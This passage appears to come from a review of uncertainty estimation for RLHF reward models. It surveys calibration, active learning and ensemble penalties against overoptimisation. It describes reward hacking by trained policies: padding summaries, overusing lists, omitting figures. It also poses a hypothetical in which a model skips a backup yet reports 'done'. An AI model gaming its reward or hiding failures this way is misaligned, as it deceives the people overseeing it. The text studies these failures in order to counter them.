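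Dropout needs only one trained model to estimate uncertainty. It sets a random selection of the embedding's entries to zero, computes the score, and repeats this with new selections. *RewardUQ* does this 20 times with a model trained by direct preference optimisation, using the implicit reward as the score. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the 20 scores, so it is low when the score hardly depends on which entries are set to zero.

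The Bayesian linear head replaces repeated scoring with a formula. The score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, r = θᵀz. Before training, the method assumes that each weight in θ follows a normal distribution around zero. Training finds the most probable weights given the comparisons, and a normal distribution around them, known as the Laplace approximation, represents the remaining uncertainty. The uncertainty of a score is then

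$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero. The matrix H records in which directions the compared answers differed, and how often.

Suppose the embedding has two entries, clarity and humour. In each of 99 comparisons, the answers differ by 1 in clarity and not at all in humour. With λ and all the w_i equal to 1, H has 100 in the clarity position and 1 in the humour position. An answer with a clarity of 1 and no humour has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1. An answer with a humour of 1 and no clarity has an uncertainty of 1, the same as before training, because the comparisons contain no information about how much evaluators value humour.

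In the full formula, w_i is largest when the model gives the two answers similar scores. *RewardUQ* leaves out the w_i factors to save computation, as earlier work did. The evaluators' choices then affect the score but not H. The uncertainty in the example would be 0.1 whether the evaluators agreed, split evenly or chose at random.

### Models that predict a spread

Other reward models output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, to represent variation in the judgements. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, tried two methods of training theirs on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence.

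With maximum likelihood, the model learns the distribution that makes the ratings most probable. If similar answers receive ratings of 2 and 4, the best fit has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The other method draws a random rating from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared distance from the actual rating R. The expected loss is (μ − R)² + s², where μ is the mean and s the standard deviation. A larger s always increases this loss, so training pushes s towards zero, and the learned value need not reflect how much ratings vary.

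The second method nevertheless produced a reward model that scored higher on RewardBench, a benchmark of nearly 3,000 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. It scored 92.9, compared with 91.7 for maximum likelihood. A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that the spread is meaningful. Lou and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty separately, by training three such models and taking the largest gap between their scores.

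Attribute ratings cost more to collect than comparisons, and Sun and colleagues show how to learn a spread from comparisons alone. Their model predicts a normal distribution for each answer's reward and averages the logistic function over all possible gaps:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(g)\big], \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_1 - \mu_2,\; s_1^2 + s_2^2\big)$$

A wider spread moves the predicted probability towards 0.5. With means of 2 and 0, the prediction is 0.88 if there is no spread and about 0.73 if the gap has a standard deviation of 2.8. A gap of exactly 1 also gives about 0.73, so the model cannot learn the difference between these last two cases from a single pair, only from the pattern across many pairs.

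To put the spread on a common scale, Sun and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya coefficient to measure how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of many other answers, and take the average overlap as the answer's uncertainty. In one test, they reversed a growing share of the training labels. Uncertainty rose as the share approached one half, where the labels contain no consistent preference, and fell again beyond it. In another, they trained the model on general preference data and tested it on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. Average uncertainty was 48 to 110 per cent higher on these than on ordinary chat.

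These subjects are very different from chat, so the second test is easy. Awkwardly, the measure also counts an answer as certain when its predicted mean is far above all the others, because it overlaps with almost none of them, unless its spread is also large. But a spread much larger than usual can reduce the overlap too. Two distributions with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1, which drops to 0.44 if one of the standard deviations rises to 10.

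### From rewards to preferences

Since only choices are observable, *RewardUQ* converts intervals for rewards into intervals for preferences. The upper bound combines the highest plausible score for the first answer with the lowest for the second, and the lower bound does the reverse. For scores of 1 and 0, each plus or minus 0.3, the bounds are

$$\sigma(1.3 - (-0.3)) = \sigma(1.6) = 0.83, \qquad \sigma(0.7 - 0.3) = \sigma(0.4) = 0.60$$

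so the first answer's chance of winning is between 60 and 83 per cent, with 73 per cent as the central estimate.

The free constant can make the interval from this conversion far too wide. The three models with scores of 1, 6 and 11 for one answer and 0, 5 and 10 for the other have averages of 6 and 5. With k = 1, both score intervals extend 5 in each direction, so the preference interval runs from σ(−9) to σ(11), or from almost 0 to almost 1, even though all three models predict the same preference, 73.1 per cent. The bounds allow for one score being too high while the other is too low, but here both are always off by the same amount in the same direction. Computing the standard deviation of the difference between the scores would avoid this problem.

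To measure calibration, *RewardUQ* groups pairs of answers by the predicted probability that the first beats the second. If the average prediction in a group is 0.8 but the first answer wins 70 per cent of the time, the group's error is 0.1. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors, weighted by group size. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, because "A beats B with probability 0.8" also means "B beats A with probability 0.2". The first answer therefore wins exactly half the time overall, so a model that always predicts 0.5 would have perfect calibration even though it can't tell which answer is better.

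A similar measure for the bounds counts an error only when the observed frequency goes beyond the predicted bound. An interval from 0 to 1 never fails this test, so the measure needs something to reward narrow intervals. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two reward intervals do not overlap, and combines confidence with accuracy in one ranking score:

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}$$

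T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident correct and confident incorrect predictions. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right and is confident about 400 of its correct predictions and 20 of its incorrect ones. With α = 0.2, the value used in the study, its score is 400/840 − 20/360 = 0.42. If it were confident about 100 incorrect predictions instead of 20, the score would fall to 0.20.

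### Early evidence from summaries

An uncertainty estimate can be well calibrated over large groups of predictions and still fail to show which individual predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found this in an early test with language models, using human comparisons of machine-written summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They started each ensemble member from the same pre-trained language model, gave it a new, random final layer, and trained the whole network on its own random half of the comparisons.

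Their practical test was active learning, in which the program chooses the comparisons for people to label, as it had in the Atari and robot experiments. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons and revealed the human label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing:

- **Least confident:** the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50 per cent.
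- **Thompson sampling:** the pair to which one randomly chosen member gives the highest reward.
- **Variance:** the pair on which the members' predictions differ most.

None of them did significantly better than random choice over five training runs with different random seeds. The first rule favours pairs on which people disagree, and another noisy label for such a pair adds little information. The variance rule should avoid this problem. However, the program could only choose among existing pairs, and creating new ones might have helped more.

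To test whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving built a synthetic evaluator. They trained one model on all the human data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew labels at random from those probabilities. They could then measure both the ensemble's error and the disagreement among its members on each pair. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42 members, so disagreement explained no more than 13 per cent of the variation in error. Training the members on different samples of the data made no significant difference.

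The averaged predictions were nevertheless reasonably well calibrated. When the ensemble gave one summary a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 per cent of the time. But the ensemble could not reliably distinguish pairs on which people split 70 to 30 from pairs it could not predict well.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to that model, but this also limits how much the members disagree. They suggested pre-training several smaller models separately. Ahmed and colleagues cite later work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles worked better when their members were pre-trained separately. They also suspect that summarisation was an unfavourable test and that epistemic uncertainty matters more for open-ended questions.

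### A comparison of methods in 2026

Most later studies picked one method and judged it by the language model it helped to train. *RewardUQ* instead compared the uncertainty estimates directly. It tested 20 small heads, eight adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head, but not full ensembles or models that predict a spread.

The researchers built the reward models from either Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen 3 that their developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

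No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but did worse than the small heads after training on the smallest dataset, UltraFeedback. Model size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. The small heads and the Bayesian head rely on a fixed embedding, and they did much better with a model already trained to judge answers. With a general model as the starting point, adapters and dropout did better, because they also train the underlying network. Most earlier studies had started from general models, and the researchers believe many would have benefited from a different choice.

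Larger models brought diminishing returns. They made more confident correct predictions, but their confident mistakes did not decrease as much. Calibration was usually reasonable, with an expected calibration error below 0.10 and an error for the bounds below 0.04. Exceptions included the small heads on the largest Qwen model, whose bounds were suddenly much worse.

These rankings depend partly on k, the multiplier that sets the width of the intervals. The study used 2 for the small heads and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. If two scores are 1 and 0, each with an uncertainty of 0.4, the intervals do not overlap at k = 0.5, so the prediction counts as confident. At k = 2 they overlap, and it does not. Different methods may need different multipliers because their raw uncertainties have different scales, but the choice affects which method appears to separate good predictions from bad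 ones.

The good calibration in *RewardUQ* is consistent with Gleave and Irving, who also found good calibration, along with a weak link between disagreement and error. *RewardUQ* did not repeat their test with a synthetic evaluator. It also left out reinforcement learning, to separate the quality of the estimates from the many other things that affect a training run. Its results therefore describe answers in a fixed benchmark, and a policy that optimises against a reward model may produce very different answers.

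### Does choosing comparisons help?

Labelling takes enough human time to make active learning attractive. Gleave and Irving calculated that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take four years of full-time work. Results from active learning since then have been mixed.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a two-step selection rule in online direct preference optimisation, where the language model keeps writing new answers and learns from fresh comparisons of them. The rule chose the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Other models, ranging from a small, weak judge to members of the GPT-5 family, supplied the labels. The trained models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

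Selection brought little or no consistent improvement in how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random choice. Oh and colleagues think the model's own answers already provide varied and relevant comparisons, so a random sample is hard to improve on.

The method did seem to prevent some training failures. For Gemma-2B on a task about harmless answers, training on randomly chosen comparisons from one judge lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, because some runs collapsed. With selected comparisons, accuracy barely changed and results varied little between runs. The benefit was much smaller for the other models.

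*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its new methods for choosing uncertain pairs consistently improved on existing methods in both reward model accuracy and best-of-N sampling. It also gives a theoretical limit on the number of labels needed, which depends on the difficulty of the particular problem.

The two studies used different selection rules and measured different things, so both may be right. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which did not use disagreement between reward models, and their finding concerns labels that come from a model and cost little. A slow selection method could still be worthwhile if it chose more useful comparisons and so saved hours of expert time. Selection did choose more useful comparisons in the small grid that Clarke studied, because informative clips were rare there. Summaries of the same post, or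 answers sampled from one capable model, may all be about equally informative.

### Evaluators who differ

Much of what looks like noise comes from differences between people. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, point to one dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who differ in expertise and attention as well as background. In their model, all evaluators share one reward function but differ in reliability:

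$$P(y_1 \succ y_0) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-s(x)\,[r(y_1) - r(y_0)]\big)}$$

Here s(x) is the reliability of an evaluator with characteristics x. When the reward gap is 1, an evaluator with a reliability of 2 picks the better answer 88 per cent of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62 per cent of the time. If reliability is negative, the evaluator tends to pick the worse answer.

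Doubling every reward and halving every reliability would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so Liu and colleagues assume that part of the reliability function is known in advance. Their algorithm alternates between improving its reward estimates and its reliability estimates. They prove that it converges if it starts close enough to the true values and several other conditions hold, including that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

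The result is a confidence interval for each reward, which developers can use to test whether an apparent difference between two answers could be due to chance. These intervals account for careless evaluators but not for evaluators who want different things, because the model has only one reward function. If one group prefers short answers and another prefers long ones, the model can only treat one group as unreliable or perverse, or give length almost no weight.

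*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It uses the spread of several ratings of the same action to measure disagreement between people, and an ensemble of networks that each estimate the action's long-term value to measure what the system has not learned. This method requires repeated ratings, which ordinary preference datasets often lack. Recording who gave each answer can also help, because some apparent noise can then be explained by predictable differences between groups.

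### When the whole ensemble is wrong

The proofs about partial observability suggest a more serious limit on these estimates. With unlimited data, standard reward modelling learns the observation return, which reflects what the evaluator believes happened. Lang and colleagues did not study ensembles, but their result implies that every member able to represent the observation return will learn it, apart from the free constant, given enough data. If all members can do so, they will agree about which behaviour is better, even where the evaluator was wrong.

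In the backup example, the screen shows "done" whether the model makes the backup or skips it, so every member of the ensemble would score both actions at 2. The members would not disagree, even though the score for skipping the backup is too high by 6.

The label-reversal test by Sun and colleagues is consistent with this. Their model was uncertain when half the labels were reversed and grew confident again as the share of reversed labels rose towards 100 per cent. Its uncertainty measured whether the labels agreed with each other, which they can do even when they are wrong. In the simplified Bayesian head, the uncertainty does not depend on the labels and shrinks as similar comparisons accumulate.

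With limited data, disagreement between ensemble members might still give some warning. Some members might learn to recognise a skipped backup from clear cases elsewhere in the data, while others learn to reward the word "done". More comparisons by the same evaluators would then make the members agree, which would remove the warning without correcting the error.

A learner that knew how the evaluator forms beliefs could do better. Given the evaluator's belief of 0.75, it would have the equation 0.75x + 0.25y = 2, where x is the value of a backup and y is the value of skipping it. If its prior for each value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, Bayes' rule gives the following estimates.

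| | True value | Standard ensemble | Bayesian learner with the right belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup made | 4 | 2 ± 0 | 2.4 ± 1.3 |
| Backup skipped | −4 | 2 ± 0 | 0.8 ± 3.8 |

The Bayesian learner gives a probability of only about 62 per cent that making the backup is better than skipping it. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this probability, because they cannot resolve the remaining ambiguity. The uncertainty is still epistemic, since inspecting the backup drive would remove it. If the assumed figure of 0.75 were wrong, the Bayesian learner too could be confidently wrong.

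An ordinary ensemble trained with the evaluator's beliefs in its loss function might not show this uncertainty, because it would do so only if its members converged to different solutions that fit the data equally well. In the small CUDA experiments by Lang and colleagues, all ten training runs in each setting ended with the same policy despite the ambiguity. Members that start from the same pre-trained language model may be even more alike.

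None of the calibration tests described here could detect such an error. *RewardUQ* and Sun and colleagues compared predictions with preference labels, and Gleave and Irving's synthetic evaluator had itself learned from human labels. To detect the error, developers would need test cases in which someone had checked what really happened, and would have to measure how often the true preference falls inside the predicted interval.

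Some methods assume that this problem does not occur. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* explicitly assumes that the error in the reward never exceeds some function of the measured uncertainty. In the backup example, if everyone rates "done" at 2 and all the networks agree, both of the paper's uncertainty measures are zero, but the reward for skipping the backup is still too high by 6.

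## Experiments that use uncertainty to restrain optimisation

A reward model can be well calibrated on a fixed set of answers and still mislead a policy that searches for high scores. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, as happened with the frozen reward models in Atari. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers have tried to prevent it by lowering the reward where the reward model's estimated uncertainty is high. Testing this on language models requires a true score for open-ended text, which no simulator provides.

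### A large model in place of people

People could supply that score, but measuring small changes in quality at many points of a training run would take a very large number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. Their test has four steps:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, scores pairs of answers. The program marks the higher-scoring answer as preferred.
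2. A smaller "proxy" reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from these labels.
3. Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning optimises a policy against the proxy.
4. The gold model scores the optimised policy's answers, and its scores count as their true quality.

The researchers produced 100,000 comparisons this way and kept a tenth of them for validation. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

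One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidate answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. The larger set included an answer that the proxy badly overrated. Results for single questions are erratic, however, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

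### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the average gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

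The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data.

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. With 60,000 candidates, the gold score would fall to 1.16, although the proxy's score would still be rising. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, with a KL divergence of 20 and a gold score of 1.8.

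Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

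Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with a higher gold score. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error alone cannot explain the peak. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in quality. Noise accounts for the other point, but quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in quality to patterns that hold in the training data but not outside it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data,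 the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the gold-model design to test whether several proxies are harder to exploit than one. They compared three ways of turning k scores R₁, …, R_k into a single reward:

- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
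- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance-penalised:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose three reward models score answer A at 1, 1 and 7, and answer B at 2, 2 and 2. The variance is 8 for A and 0 for B.

| Objective | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 2 | B |
| Variance-penalised, λ = 0.5 | −1 | 2 | B |
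| Variance-penalised, λ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2 | A |

If the 7 is a mistake, one faulty model determines the result under the mean, but not under the worst case. But the third model may be the only one that scored an unusually good answer correctly, in which case a cautious objective rejects that answer. If all three models wrongly give A a score of 7, every objective ranks A higher.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues against choosing among such rules by hand. It proposes that a reward model should output a distribution of rewards, and that the reward used in training should be derived from it by a single principle, such as averaging over the uncertainty or guarding against the worst nearby distribution.

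### Gains against a gold model

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and proxies with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. An ensemble normally had five members, trained on the same data but with different random starting values in the final layer and a different order of training examples. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran the experiments with a quarter of the labels reversed.

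With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 candidates, the worst-case and variance-penalised objectives showed no overoptimisation. The mean objective avoided it with clean labels but not with noisy ones. For the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones (70 in the abstract).

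Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious objectives reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The comparison is useful because a stronger penalty is the obvious alternative to training five models and needs less compute.

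Coste and colleagues found that four members did clearly better than three, and that a fifth added little in most cases. The gains persisted with larger proxies and with different amounts of training data. But the label noise was random, which made the test favourable. If a quarter of all labels are reversed at random, the better answer in a clear-cut pair still wins three quarters of the time, so with enough data the models can recover the right order. Every member can also learn errors that evaluators share, such as approving a log that hides a failure, and random reversals do not test for these.

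### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They used human preference data for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. In a third task, the reward model judged whether a news summary was consistent with its source.

They also tested what makes the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the model's starting values and which sample of the text it saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five models with different pretraining seeds, and a "finetune ensemble" combines five with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning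 seeds.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers best out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the one used for selection tended to rate its choices highly, while models with other seeds rated them significantly lower. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model therefore share many mistakes.

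Averaging five models cuts the error by more than half if their errors are independent. But if each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the others', the average has an error of 0.92, and adding more models can never bring this below 0.89. The models would typically differ from their average by only about 0.4, so judging by their disagreement would make the average seem much more accurate than it is.

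In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, summaries chosen using the largest pretrain ensemble beat the starting policy's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for the finetune ensemble and 85.3 per cent for the average single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Under reinforcement learning, this judge's scores sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most with single models and least with pretrain ensembles, where it was limited to the smallest reward models. A general language model that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking when used as the judge, so the first judge probably shared some of the errors it was meant to detect.

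The choice of objective mattered less in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments than in those of Coste and colleagues. The mean usually did as well as any other objective, and the worst case was generally inferior. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at several penalty strengths, while Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during training. At a given KL divergence, a policy partway through training may not have exploited the reward model as fully as it could.

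No ensemble prevented the errors that all its members shared:

- **Lists:** In the dialogue task, about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were.
- **Length and copying:** Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and the longest sequence of characters they had in common with the post also doubled. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
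- **Missing numbers:** News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer figures. A summary that claims less is less likely to contradict its source.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still describes the evidence this way: variety in pretraining helps, but some failures are common to every member.

### Cheaper penalties

Pretraining five language models to obtain one reward is rarely practical, so some ensembles use less compute by sharing most of one network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of two such designs, in which ensembles of low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in a linear final layer.

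Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. They estimate its uncertainty from how much an answer's embedding differs from those in the preference data, with a formula much like that of the Bayesian linear head. Their method, AdvPO, then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward function:

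$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\phi \in C} \; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big] \Big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here φ is the set of weights in the final layer, C contains every φ that the data leave plausible, and y_ref is an acceptable reference answer, such as one from the starting policy. The method must use the same φ for all answers, which makes it less pessimistic than taking the worst case for each answer separately.

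For example, suppose there are two plausible reward functions. One gives answers A and B scores of 4 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 4. Both give answer C a score of 1. Taken separately, A and B each have a worst case of 0 and C has a worst case of 1, so a cautious policy always gives C. But a policy that gives A and B equally often averages 2 under either function. AdvPO's objective would score that policy higher, leaving aside the reference answers and the KL penalty.

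The researchers report that AdvPO reduced overoptimisation on dialogue and summarisation data, and that it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and earlier uncertainty penalties in evaluations that involved people. The theory behind the uncertainty formula assumes an infinitely wide neural network and an embedding that distinguishes familiar answers from unfamiliar ones.

Sun and colleagues also used a single model, their probabilistic reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on the model's predicted mean minus a multiple of its overlap-based uncertainty. As a stand-in for the true score, they trained a separate reward model on the half of the preference data that was not used to train the proxies.

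With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, this validation score began to fall after about 1,500 training steps. An ensemble of five delayed the fall slightly. With the probabilistic model, the score reached a higher peak and began to fall at about 3,000 steps. The penalty therefore extended useful training but did not prevent the decline. The validation model is also a weak proxy for the true reward, since a bias present throughout the preference data would affect both halves.

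### Stopping earlier, or collecting more data

Uncertainty penalties should be compared with simpler remedies, such as the KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but at any given KL divergence its gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using ensembles of reward models gave a higher score at the same distance from the starting policy. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting policy, including improvements, while an uncertainty penalty should ideally discourage only those that the reward model cannot score reliably.

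How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built from Qwen3, had between 0.6 and 4 billion. In their simplified theory, the average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

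$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even a perfect chooser can do no better than pick the best of those, and the expected best of N random draws grows only with the square root of ln N.

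If p is 0.01, the logarithm is 4.1 for 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 for 300,000. A hundred times as much data therefore roughly doubles the KL divergence worth allowing, but raises the largest possible gain by only about 45 per cent. Developers who allow more divergence than this gain nothing further in this theory and risk exploiting the proxy's errors.

The experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and M itself explained only 57 per cent. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the square root of ln M fitted significantly better than ln M. The results help to set a KL limit, but they do not show whether an uncertainty penalty would improve on it, because Aouad and colleagues did not test ensembles,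 human preferences or reinforcement learning.

Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Under the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the gold score. With the illustrative values above, two rounds would raise the score from 1.8 to 3.0. Gao and colleagues derived this result by assuming that the coefficients stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, but they did not test it. The result agrees with the Atari experiments, where continued feedback corrected the reward model.

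### Why optimisation undermines the estimate

Developers usually check calibration on answers like those in the training data, but optimisation moves the policy towards high-scoring answers that may be unlike any of them. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this effect in their reward models, whose rankings of the policy's answers diverged further as reinforcement learning proceeded, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

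A penalty can respond to growing disagreement between reward models, but it is less effective when they all extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose three reward models have learned to score a summary by its length L, with weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their average score is L and their variance is about 0.0067L². With λ = 0.5, the variance-penalised reward keeps rising until L reaches 150. If the summaries in the training data had lengths of around 1, the penalty would not discourage longer summaries until they were about 150 times as long.

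Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same problem with other methods that do not measure distance from the data, including dropout. They recommend methods that represent this distance explicitly.

A penalty also makes the uncertainty estimate part of what the policy optimises. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean reward, but only by about 20 per cent when the objective also penalised variance. The gold score showed that the penalty had helped. Without a gold score, low disagreement would be ambiguous, because a policy can achieve it by giving familiar answers or by finding answers that all the reward models overrate. Developers who want to use disagreement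 as a warning would do better to measure it with reward models that were not used to train the policy.

### What a gold model cannot show

The gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth, so the evaluator cannot be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and mention the robot hand's false grasp. The riddle shows how artificial this truth can be. The proxy picked an answer about a pothole from 30,000 candidates, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

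The gold model also receives the same text as the proxy. In the backup example, both models would receive the word "done", and nothing in their input would show whether the backup existed. A policy that learned to skip every backup would not get a lower gold score, so the researchers' graph would show no overoptimisation. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the gold score measures the observation return, and the experiment tests how well a proxy approximates it.

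To include information that evaluators cannot see, an experiment would need two scorers. One would measure true quality from the complete record, including the backup drive, and the other would supply the labels after seeing only the screen. Researchers could then check whether an uncertainty penalty helps with answers that the labels overrate. Wen and colleagues' question-answering task was close to this arrangement, since the reward model never saw the passage but the benchmark recorded the correct answer. However, their study did not test uncertainty penalties.

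The policies in these experiments also had limited capabilities. Gao and colleagues did not think theirs could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that the fitted curves may not hold for systems that can.
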